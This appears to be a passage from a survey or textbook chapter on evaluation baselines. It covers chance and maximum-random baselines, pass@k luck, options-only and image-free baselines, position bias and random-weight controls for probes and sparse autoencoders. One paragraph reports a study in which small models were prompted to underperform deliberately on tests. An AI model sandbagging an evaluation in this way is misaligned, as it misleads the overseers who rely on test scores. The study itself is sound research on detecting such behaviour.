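Another remedy is to make the options harder to eliminate. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the options of several questions and has the model pick each answer from the pool. Pooling five four-option questions lowers the chance of guessing any one answer from 1/4 to 1/20, and the chance of guessing all five from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1.9 million. Pooling doesn't lower the score of a model that recognises the right answers, provided that no option fits two questions. But a model that relied on elimination now also has to reject the answers to the other questions, and the paper calls the points it loses "elimination credit".

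### Scores below chance

Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions gets 17 or fewer right about 4% of the time. A score much lower than that needs another explanation. The model may favour an option that is seldom right, as the base model that always answered "A" did. The grading program may also fail to find an answer in the model's text and mark the question wrong. Guessing always produces a valid answer, so a model that often fails to give one can score below 25% even if most of its valid answers are right.

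A model can also score low by avoiding answers it could have gotten right. Clinicians use this idea to detect feigned memory loss, because someone who can't remember will score near chance, and scoring reliably lower requires knowledge. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested three small models on ten-option questions, where chance is 10%. When told to pick the least likely answer, Qwen-2.5-7B scored as low as 2.4% on about 167 economics questions, which is too far below chance to be explained by guessing and is therefore evidence of ability. But when told to underperform deliberately, none of the models scored significantly below chance in any of four subjects. Llama-3-8B moved many of its answers to options E and F, regardless of which option was correct. A score near chance can therefore come from a model that scores higher when prompted to answer correctly.

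### The best of several prompts

Evaluators often run a test with many prompts and report the best score. Yauney and Mimno argue that the best of *t* prompts should be compared with the best of *t* guessers.

Let *F*(*k*) be the probability that one guesser gets at most *k* questions right. The best of *t* independent guessers gets at most *k* right only if all of them do, which has probability *F*(*k*)ᵗ. The probability that the best guesser gets exactly *k* right is therefore

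P(max = *k*) = *F*(*k*)ᵗ − *F*(*k* − 1)ᵗ.

The expected best score is the sum of each *k* times its probability, divided by *n*. Yauney and Mimno call this the maximum random baseline. For ten guessers on 100 two-option questions, it is about 57.5%. A single guesser has only a 6.7% chance of getting 58 or more right, but the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. On a test of 1,000 questions, it takes more than 10,000 guessers for the expected best score to reach 57.5%.

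Yauney and Mimno applied this baseline to six models that were already modest in 2024, including Llama-2-7b and OLMo-7B, compressed to four bits per weight. They used 16 tasks with at most 200 questions each and tried up to 200 sets of solved examples in the prompt. The best prompt scored above ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those (22%) it fell short of the maximum random baseline. This happened less often where evaluators had tried fewer prompts or used longer tests. In another group's published results, which used ten prompts per task, the share was 3.3% on one set of tasks and 6.0% on another.

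To see which baseline better predicts success on new questions, Yauney and Mimno chose the best prompt on three quarters of each task's questions and tested it on the rest. The ordinary baseline was right slightly more often about whether the prompt would beat chance (82% against 79%), but mostly because the prompt usually did. The maximum random baseline wrongly predicted success less often, which probably matters more to evaluators who can use their held-out questions only once.

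The maximum random baseline is still a lenient threshold because it is an average. The best of ten guessers will reach 58% about half the time. To keep that probability below 5%, the threshold has to rise to 64%, compared with 59% for a single guesser. The calculation also treats the prompts as independent guessers. If a model gives nearly the same answers under all ten prompts, it has had fewer than ten independent chances to be lucky, and the threshold is too high. Calculating the threshold also requires knowing *t*, the number of times the evaluation data was used. In a random sample of 20 papers from a 2023 conference, Yauney and Mimno found three that reported the best score over several prompts, and only one of these reported *t*.

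### Many tries at one question

Luck grows faster when a model gets several tries at each question and needs only one success. Evaluators call this score pass@*k*. A guesser with probability *p* of success on each try has

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that guesses at random among four options has a 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 99%, chance of being right at least once in 16 tries. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@*k* results for this reason. Open-ended questions are harder to guess, but how much harder depends on how many answers are plausible. The table shows what uniform guessing would score.

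| Possible answers | 1 try | 16 tries | 64 tries | 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 options | 25% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 30 numbers | 3.3% | 42% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 numbers | 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 64% |

The middle row corresponds to a set of probability problems whose correct answers took only 30 different values. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) examined these problems. A base model solved every one at least once in 8,192 tries. The last row corresponds to AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

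These figures matter for a dispute about RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer and gives the reward). Models trained this way usually beat their base models on a single try, but the base models often catch up or pull ahead when both get hundreds of tries. Some researchers concluded that the base models could already solve the problems, though part of the catching up could be luck.

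In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) built a guesser for open-ended questions that ignores the question and submits the *k* most common answers from the training data. On 128 competition-style mathematics problems with 1,000 tries each, this list contained the right answer 73% of the time, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97%. Ten answers from that model plus 990 from the list reached 91%, so most of the model's advantage over the list came from just ten answers. All the models in the older Pythia family did worse than the list. Yona and colleagues read ten right answers from the largest Pythia model and found that nine followed from wrong reasoning. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because the list never repeats an answer and a model often does. Still, it shows that a guesser can reach a high pass@*k* without reading the problem.

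Several proposals try to remove the effect of lucky guesses from repeated sampling. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping *k*, the number of tries per problem, between 2 and 32. This range works for mathematics problems with many possible answers, but 32 tries is far too many for a question with four options, because random guessing would almost certainly hit the right answer at least once.

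Dragoi and colleagues instead count the problems that a model solves in at least a share τ of its tries, a measure they call Cover@τ. With four options, any τ well above 0.25 excludes uniform guessing, provided there are enough tries to estimate the success rate. On average across five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the base model solved 14.9% at τ = 0.2 and 1.1% at τ = 0.8. After a common form of RLVR, it solved 22.7% and 12.0%. Pass@*k* is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. As *k* grows, nearly all the weight moves to values near zero, where a problem solved rarely and by luck counts as much as one solved reliably.

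The strictest scoring rule requires a right answer on every try. For five options and ten tries, *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) puts the probability of doing this by guessing at about one in ten million. That figure assumes each guess is independent, but a model that always answers "C" will be right all ten times whenever "C" is correct. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) therefore also recommends shuffling the options between tries and requiring the model to choose the same answer each time, whatever its letter.

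*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a try only if the final answer is right and another language model approves the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written out before the answer. On AIME problems, the base model caught up with the RLVR model under ordinary pass@*k*, but under CoT-Pass@K it stayed behind at every number of tries up to 1,024.

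This result depends on whether the judge detects bad reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions and left the final answer alone. Three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues had used, accepted 92% to 98% of the altered solutions, about as many as of the originals. Two of the judges were much stricter when the final answer was wrong, but CoT-Pass@K already excludes wrong answers. A changed number may be a less serious flaw than those in a guessing model's reasoning, and the judges did reject many correct answers from older models, for which pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points. For newer models, the average gap was only 4.1 points. For now, a reliability threshold or a list of common answers is a better guard against luck, because neither relies on a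 judge.

### What beating chance establishes

A model can beat uniform guessing by favouring the most common answer. If it also beats majority-class guessing by more than luck would explain, its answers must depend on something in the items, though not necessarily on the skill the test is named for. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) answered university and school science questions by picking the option whose subject was most prominent in Wikipedia, without using the question text. This rule scored up to 9.0% above the guessing baseline. The subjects of correct answers tend to be more prominent in large collections of text than those of the wrong options, and language models learn from such collections.

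*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* checks whether a model can find the keyed option from the options alone by pairing each question with the options of another question. A model that relies on the question should then score at chance. A model that still picks the keyed option more often than chance is responding to clues in the options, and its score on the original test overstates its medical knowledge.

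## Answer preferences and clues that raise scores without the skill

Always picking the most prominent option beat chance on science questions, though it takes no knowledge of science. A model may also raise its score without the skill the test is meant to measure by favouring a certain letter or place in the list, or by responding to clues that the question writers left in the options. An evaluator can measure both effects, but the measurements are easy to misread.

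### Letters and positions

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes token bias, where a model favours a particular letter, perhaps because "A" is more common in English text than "D", from position bias, where it favours a place in the list, such as the last option. Moving the right answer around the list reveals the combined effect of the two biases but can't separate them, because the answer's letter changes with its place.

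*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results on MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, with every right answer placed in slot A, then in B, C and D. With five solved examples in the prompt, the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.9 points lower when the right answers were in B than when they were in A. For GPT-5.2, the gap between the best and worst slots was 2.2 to 8.1 points, depending on the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually narrowed the gap, but GPT-5.2 still had a 20.8-point gap on Chinese questions. Large models therefore have weaker preferences for particular letters in English, but a gap of eight points is still larger than many fine-tuning gains.

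As with the base model that always answered "A", these habits change the total score only if the answer key is uneven. Tests written by language models may well have uneven keys, since most of the models in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) tended to put the correct answer at A when they wrote mathematics questions. Tests written by people can be uneven too. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal judges, where A is correct 28.9% of the time. On several thousand of them, Llama 3.1 8B saw only the four options, answered "A" 92% of the time and scored 29.2%. That is 4.2 points above the 25% expected from random guessing, too large a difference to be luck over so many questions, but the preference for A would give 28.7% by itself.

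To remove the habit from the score, Ovcharov runs the test four times, with the right answer in a different slot each time. Suppose a model picks slot *j* with probability *r*ⱼ whatever the options say. When the right answer is always in slot *j*, the model's accuracy is *r*ⱼ. The four accuracies add up to 1,

*r*_A + *r*_B + *r*_C + *r*_D = 1,

so their average is 25% however strong the habit is. An average reliably above 25% must come from what the options say. After this kind of correction, 14 of 18 models stayed within about three points of chance, while GPT-5.6 was still 26.5 points above it and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24 points, without having seen a single question.

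### Clues in the wording

Some options sound more familiar than others. In an example from Zotos and colleagues, the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, and a guesser who favours well-known names gains a point if the answer is Paris. If developers fine-tune a model to answer "Paris", the same preference can be mistaken for learning. Other options sound more plausible to someone who knows the field. A question in the Ukrainian exam about what a child under 14 may do independently includes the options "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions", and only the first phrase comes from the country's Civil Code.

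The correct option may also look different from the others. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a chemistry question with ten options, nine of which end in the unit J/K. The correct answer is the tenth, a 0 with no unit. In a biology question from the same benchmark, the correct option lists six parts of a cell and every other option lists three. Spotting a missing unit takes no knowledge of chemistry, unlike telling a genuine legal phrase from a false one, which takes some knowledge of law.

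### Withholding part of the input

Evaluators use a partial-input baseline to measure how much such clues raise scores. They withhold part of each test item, usually a part that the task should be impossible without, such as the question in a science exam or the picture in a vision test. They then run or train a model on the rest, grade its answers as usual, and compare the score with chance and with majority-class guessing. A score reliably above chance means that the remaining text carries information about the answer.

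The method became common in research on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentences for SNLI, a well-known dataset for this task, and their wording often revealed the label. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained a model on the second sentences alone, and it labelled 70% of the test pairs correctly.

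A low score from a partial-input baseline doesn't prove that a dataset is free of clues, because some clues appear only when parts of the input are combined. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an example from SNLI. When the second sentence describes a crying child and the last noun of the first is "camera", the label tends to be "contradiction", presumably because children in photographs smile at the camera. A model given the second sentence and that one noun labelled such pairs correctly without the rest of the first sentence. A model without the noun failed.

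Prompting a model with the options but not the question shows only which clues it already responds to. Training it on the options, with the right answers marked, also lets it learn clues specific to one dataset, such as the style of the language model that wrote the wrong options. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, this way. They used each benchmark's own training set if it had one, and otherwise trained the model on half of the test set and scored it on the other half. Given only the options from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model scored 23% before this training and 41% after it.

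| Benchmark | Guessing | Trained on options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |

MMMU-Pro consists of questions about images, and the classifier saw neither the image nor the question. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, with the extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. Guessing therefore scores 15 points lower than on MMLU, but the classifier scored slightly higher. It reached 61% on an imitation of MMLU for which a language model wrote both the questions and the options. Chandak and colleagues conclude that machine-written options make the problem worse. They propose giving the model the question without the options and having a second model compare its free-form answer with the correct one.

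The trained score describes the dataset and doesn't show that any other model uses the same clues. It matters most for a model fine-tuned on questions from the same source as the test, since that model could have learned them too. The developer in the pharmacology example could fine-tune another copy of the base model on the same training data with the question text deleted. If this copy scored 50% when given only the options of the test questions, clues could account for most of the fine-tuned model's 60%. For a base model that never trained on such questions, the prompted score is usually more relevant.

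### Working out the missing question

A model that sees only the answer options may guess the question and then answer it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that this is an acceptable way to succeed. They gave 12 models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question text. All 12 scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning before answering significantly raised options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

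Balepur, Desai and Rudinger then classified the strategies in 180 pieces of written reasoning from three of the models. Some were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements, looked for patterns among the options or tried to reconstruct the question. When a model stated a question and answered correctly, its question matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it answered wrongly.

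The contrast between 83% and 9% is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that picks a wrong option and then writes a question to fit it will almost never write the original question, because that question has a different answer. The 83% for correct answers is more informative, though a model could also pick the odd one out and then find a question to fit it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger also treat written reasoning as soft evidence of how a model reached its answer.

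Whether reconstructing missing material undermines a score depends on what the test is meant to measure. A model that infers a chemistry question from its answer options and then answers it has shown some knowledge of chemistry. But if the test is meant to measure how well a model reads a passage or interprets an X-ray, a model that only infers what the missing passage or image probably contained hasn't shown that skill.

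*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction in a tool for checking benchmarks. Three strong models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. The tool reports a shortcut only if they answer correctly and GPT-5, one of the three, judges that the guessed question differs from the original. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this rule reduced the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%. GPT-5's judgements agreed with those of human annotators 82% of the time. The 6% is probably too low, because the models answer before guessing the question, so a shortcut is not reported if a good guess follows it.

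Removing the reported shortcuts from 12 benchmarks left the ranking of ten models unchanged, and GPT-5's average score fell only from 87.8% to 87.7%. But *BenchMarker* relies on prompting and can miss clues that a model learns only through training. It finds shortcuts in 12% of questions in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, whereas Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier beat chance by 14 points on MMLU and 31 on MMLU-Pro.

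An obvious fix is to delete the questions that a model can answer without the question text, and Ovcharov tested this on the Ukrainian exam. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options of each question, in eight random orders, and dropped every question it answered correctly five or more times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, again without the question text, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. A benchmark filtered with one model can therefore still contain many clues that a stronger model can use. Models scored at chance on LEXam, another law exam, where some options, such as "i and iii", refer to statements in the question and are meaningless without them.

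### Questions about images, answered without them

Models that handle both images and text can score well on image benchmarks without seeing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran four leading models on six such benchmarks with the images removed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and they often described the missing image in confident detail. Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading image models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average.

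The wording of the prompt affects this baseline. GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they sent the question without comment. An evaluator who uses only the guessing prompt will underestimate how well models can score on the benchmark without images. When the prompt doesn't mention that the image is missing, models seldom point it out. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models answered 1,116 science questions, and their accuracy was 35.5% with images and 21.0% without them. They pointed out the missing visual evidence they needed in only 9.2% of the runs without images.

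A model can score highly without images by using knowledge or regularities in the test, and comparing prompting with training helps to tell these apart. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) split each test into parts and scored a text-only Qwen2-7B on each part after training it on the others. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. Some clues were crude. In another benchmark's questions about which object is closer to the camera, books were closer in 60 of 64 cases. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, training made little difference, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images or special training, probably mostly from knowledge.

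Some newer tests do require the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) removed the images and videos from 522 tasks and gave GPT-6 Astra three tries at each. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four on all three tries, which suggests lucky guesses. On the original questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered models' scores by 34 to 61 points.

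### Why subtracting the scores misleads

Suppose a model scores 76% with images and 40% without them. Crediting the other 36 points to vision assumes that clues add as many points to the full score as they earn on their own, which is the additivity assumption from the grammar experiments.

Suppose a model can answer a share *s* of the questions by looking at the image and a share *c* from clues in the text, and gets a question right if either method works. The full score then depends on how much the two sets of questions overlap. With *s* = 60% and *c* = 40%:

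| Overlap between the two sets | Full score | Without images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% | 60 points |
| As much as chance would produce | 76% | 40% | 36 points |
| Clues work only where vision also works | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

In every row, the model would answer 60% of the questions using vision alone, but the difference ranges from 20 to 60 points. The rescaling formula for guessing, with *c* in place of chance, gives the correct 60% in the middle row, but 100% in the first row and 33% in the last.

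The difference can also overstate how much vision contributes, because models may refuse to answer without the image. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) found no readable choice in 67.5% of gpt-5-nano's answers without images, compared with 10.3% with them. If a model could get 50% right from the text but declines to answer a random 60% of the questions, it will score 20%, and the difference will overstate vision's contribution by 30 points.

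Models can do equally well with and without the image on many questions by chance. Degtiarev and colleagues found that three models together did so on 20.2% of the questions in MMStar, a benchmark built to require images. When they randomly reassigned the image-free results to other questions, the share was still 17.0%. On more than half of the questions in the original 20.2%, all three models were wrong both times.

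Subtracting the score without images can also distort comparisons between models. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0% and 49.6%. The differences are 28.1 and 18.4 points, which makes GPT-5.1 look much better at using images. Asadi and colleagues then kept only the 428 questions that neither of these models nor Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image. On these, the two models were nearly tied, with GPT-5.1 at 67.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 68.2%. All of GPT-5.1's lead came from questions that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image. The 428 questions are a selected quarter of the test, so they don't measure vision perfectly either, but they don't support the ranking from subtraction.

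The same problem affects claims about fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions generated from the same templates as VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with vision and by 18.8 without it. Most of the gain therefore did not require vision, which a comparison of only the scores with vision before and after fine-tuning would have missed. But the remaining 1.6 points may understate how much the model learned to use vision, because the more questions it can answer from clues, the fewer are left where vision could raise its score. After Brown and colleagues removed the most guessable questions, the gains were 17.4 points with vision and 11.7 without, a difference of 5.7.

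For SNLI, changing the first sentence, which the baseline withholds, tests more directly whether a model uses it. A model trained on both sentences scored 91%, 21 points above the 70% achieved from the second sentence alone. Srikanth and Rudinger chose 300 sentence pairs that simple models had labelled correctly, mostly pairs likely to contain clues, and rewrote the first sentence of each so that the correct label changed. A model that had only followed clues in the second sentence should have failed on most of the rewritten pairs. The model trained on both sentences averaged 73%, so it used the first sentence far more often than the 21-point gap suggests, although it got only 42% correct when the label changed from "neither" to "implies". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied similar edits more widely and found that reliance on clues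 varies with the task and the dataset.

A test can also include such changes from the start. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) pairs each question with two images that require opposite answers. Without the images, a model that always gives the same valid answer to the same text gets exactly one of the two right, so it scores 50% whatever clues the text contains. With the images, three of four models scored about 30 to 36 points higher. The fourth, LLaVA, gained 3.7 points, too few to rule out luck.

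## Networks with random weights, and probes that learn the task themselves

A random-weight control replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers but keeps the input, architecture and measuring method. If the result stays the same, training did not produce it. A random-weight network is the untrained control for claims about pretraining, as the base model is for claims about fine-tuning. A partial-input baseline, by contrast, keeps the trained model and removes part of the input.

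Comparing a trained network with a random one is rarely interesting on an ordinary test, because the random network's answers have nothing to do with the questions. The comparison becomes important when researchers study the inside of a network. As a language model reads a text, each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers then train a second, smaller system to detect something in those activations, such as a word's grammatical role. That system may also succeed on an untrained network, because activations produced by random weights still contain information about the text.

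### Ways to remove the training

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared four ways to build the control, using Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released the weights from before the first training step.

| Control | What the researchers change | What can still produce a high score |
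|---|---|---|
| Original initialisation | They restore the weights from before training | Architecture, input text, measuring method |
| Re-randomised weights | They redraw each weight matrix with the mean and variance of the trained one | All of these, plus the overall scale of the trained weights |
| Re-randomised weights with trained embeddings | They do the same but keep the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back | All of these, plus what the embeddings learned |
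| Noise as input | They keep the trained weights but feed in a new random vector for every token | Mainly the measuring method |

Training changes both the size and the arrangement of a network's weights, so the network at its original initialisation differs from the trained one in both. Re-randomising the trained weights removes most of the difference in size. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, re-randomised networks resembled the trained ones more closely than the originally initialised networks did, which they suspect is due to the size of the weights. The original initialisation is the better control for testing whether training caused a result, since training also changes the size of the weights. Re-randomised weights are better suited to testing the narrower claim that the result depends on what the trained weights encode.

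### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap and colleagues used these controls to test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

**x** ≈ Σⱼ *z*ⱼ**d**ⱼ,

where almost all the coefficients *z*ⱼ are zero. An encoder computes the coefficients, and a decoder holds the directions **d**ⱼ. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. The hope is that a latent stands for one concept, so that it is active on legal terms, say, and on nothing else. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the activation had numbers, and 32 of them were active at a time.

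These dictionaries are too large to check by hand, so researchers have a language model read passages on which a latent is active and write an explanation of what the latent responds to. A language model then judges from this explanation alone whether marked tokens in other passages activate the latent. Heap and colleagues evaluate these judgments by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

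The test covered models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and used 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and its randomised versions overlapped. Only the noise input brought the score down to near chance. The smallest random networks scored noticeably lower, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could tell trained one-layer networks from random ones.

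Explanations of a random network can be accurate because many latents respond to a single token. If a latent is active whenever the word "river" appears, the explanation is easy to write and easy to apply, and the network need not have learned anything about rivers. To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If a share *p*ᵢ of the activity falls on token *i*, the entropy is

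*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it tended to stay low. The entropy was also high for the noise input, where latents respond to no token consistently, so high entropy alone does not show learning. A latent is a better candidate for a learned concept if it has both high entropy and an accurate explanation.

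These results show that a good average interpretability score would probably have appeared in an untrained network too, so the score is not evidence that the network has learned. They don't rule out that autoencoders find something real in trained networks.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

The autoencoder is also a trained network, so it needs its own control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and limited what the autoencoder could learn. One baseline froze the decoder's directions at random values, another froze the encoder's weights at random values, and a third let the decoder's directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher.

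On activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on three measures. For interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained autoencoders 0.90. For probing, which means finding a given concept in a few latents, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. For causal editing, which changes one property of the model's output by changing latents, they were 0.73 and 0.72. The gap was larger for reconstruction, where the baselines scored 0.79 and the trained autoencoders 0.85.

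These baselines are only partly random. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, and vice versa. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. The experiment therefore shows that an autoencoder can do well on these measures when a large part of what it was supposed to learn is fixed in advance, but not that random dictionaries are as good as learned ones.

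Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right directions. They made artificial activations by adding up about 20 directions at a time from a known set of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as they seem to be in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%. This failure can be seen without a baseline because the true directions are known, but nobody has such a list for a real network, which is why the frozen controls are useful.

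### Cases where training clearly matters

Random networks don't match trained ones on everything. Karvonen and colleagues, whom Heap and colleagues cite, found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues' explanation is that words already divide language into rare and meaningful pieces, which a random network passes on. A fork by a knight is a useful concept in chess, but no single symbol in the record of a game stands for it.

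Brain data separate trained networks from random ones even more clearly. In *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), people learned simple video games in a brain scanner. The researchers fed descriptions of the same game states to language models and used the models' activations to predict the participants' brain activity. The correlation between predicted and actual activity in 21 participants was 6.4 to 6.9 times as high for trained models as for random networks with the same architecture. The correlations were small, reaching about 0.07 to 0.10 in visual areas for the strongest models, but the scanner signal is noisy and similar studies report values in this range.

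Botos and colleagues chose the layer where the trained model did best and measured the random network at the same layer, although it might have done better at another. This favours the trained model but is unlikely to account for a sixfold difference, so the comparison still rules out architecture and input format as the main explanation. They also shuffled the order of the activations within each episode, level or game. This lowered the correlation substantially, which rules out the possibility that the model only tracked which game or level a person was playing.

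### When random weights do better

In medical signal processing, the same control has produced opposite results on different datasets. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of REVE and BIOT, two networks pretrained on EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp). She then repeated the procedure with random weights in the networks. The scores are AUROCs, and one point is 0.01.

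| Task | Network | Pretrained | Random weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting seizures | REVE | 0.793 | 0.691 | +10.2 points |
| Normal, mild impairment or dementia | REVE | 0.570 | 0.667 | −9.7 points |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.767 | 0.574 | +19.3 points |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.633 | +5.4 points |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.835 | +0.1 points |

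On the seizure task, random weights scored 19.1 points above chance, and pretraining added another 10.2. With chance as the only baseline, all 29.3 points would have seemed to come from pretraining. In BIOT's comparison of Alzheimer's patients with healthy people, 33.6 points would have seemed to come from pretraining, although pretrained and random weights differed by 0.1 points.

The loss of 9.7 points appeared in all three runs, each with its own random weights, although the runs reused the same 1,187 recordings. Pretraining may have caused this loss without removing information about dementia. Before classification, Zare reduced REVE's 38,912 numbers per recording to the 50 combinations that varied most. If pretraining made something else vary more, such as recording conditions, she may have discarded the information about dementia in this step. The result still counts against the claim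 that pretraining helped under this procedure.

A network can beat random weights and still not be useful. On the dementia task, simple hand-designed features, such as signal strength in different frequency bands, scored 0.734, higher than REVE with either set of weights. On the seizure task, pretrained REVE was 5.4 points ahead of the strongest hand-designed alternative, but the 95% interval, −0.4 to 11.2 points, included zero.

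*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) compared six pretrained EEG models with randomly initialised copies. On sleep and emotion tasks, the random copy matched or beat the pretrained version for half of the models. In the researchers' own model, a classifier trained to detect imagined movements reached an AUROC of 0.708 from an early stage but only 0.507 from the final output. The random copy showed the same early peak, so the architecture probably produced it.

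How researchers choose a layer can distort such comparisons. When Jeon and colleagues picked the best layer by its test score, the reported peak was on average 0.034 higher than when they picked it on separate validation data, and in one case 0.191 higher. They also fully retrained each pretrained model and its randomly initialized twin on the task, and gave the twin a higher learning rate because it had more to learn. At a shared rate, the twin would have learned too little and pretraining would have looked more helpful than it was. Only 5 of 30 gains from pretraining exceeded twice the spread between repeated runs.

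### Arithmetic with random layers

A network can also be only partly random. A transformer has embeddings that turn tokens and their positions into vectors, layers that process the vectors, and an output table that turns the result back into tokens. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the layers at random values and trained only the embeddings and the output table. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, the network added ten-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. It also reached 100% on modular addition (finding the remainder when a sum is divided by 199), including on sums absent from its training data.

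The random networks had to be wide. With vectors of 16 numbers, their accuracy fell to 26.6% on ten-digit addition and 1.3% on modular addition, while fully trained networks of the same width reached 67.5% and 97.2%. Zhong and Andreas argue that wide random layers already contain many computations, and that training the embeddings steers the input into a part of the network that happens to perform the right one.

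Whether the random layers could already add depends on how much of the solution the embeddings supply. For modular addition, the trained embeddings arranged the numbers in circles, as in fully trained networks, so training contributed part of the method. But the embeddings stored arbitrary facts poorly. In a test of pure memorisation, a network with random layers learned 4.5% of the associations, while a fully trained one learned 80.5%. It therefore seems that the random layers contributed a useful computation, but that the network could not add without trained embeddings.

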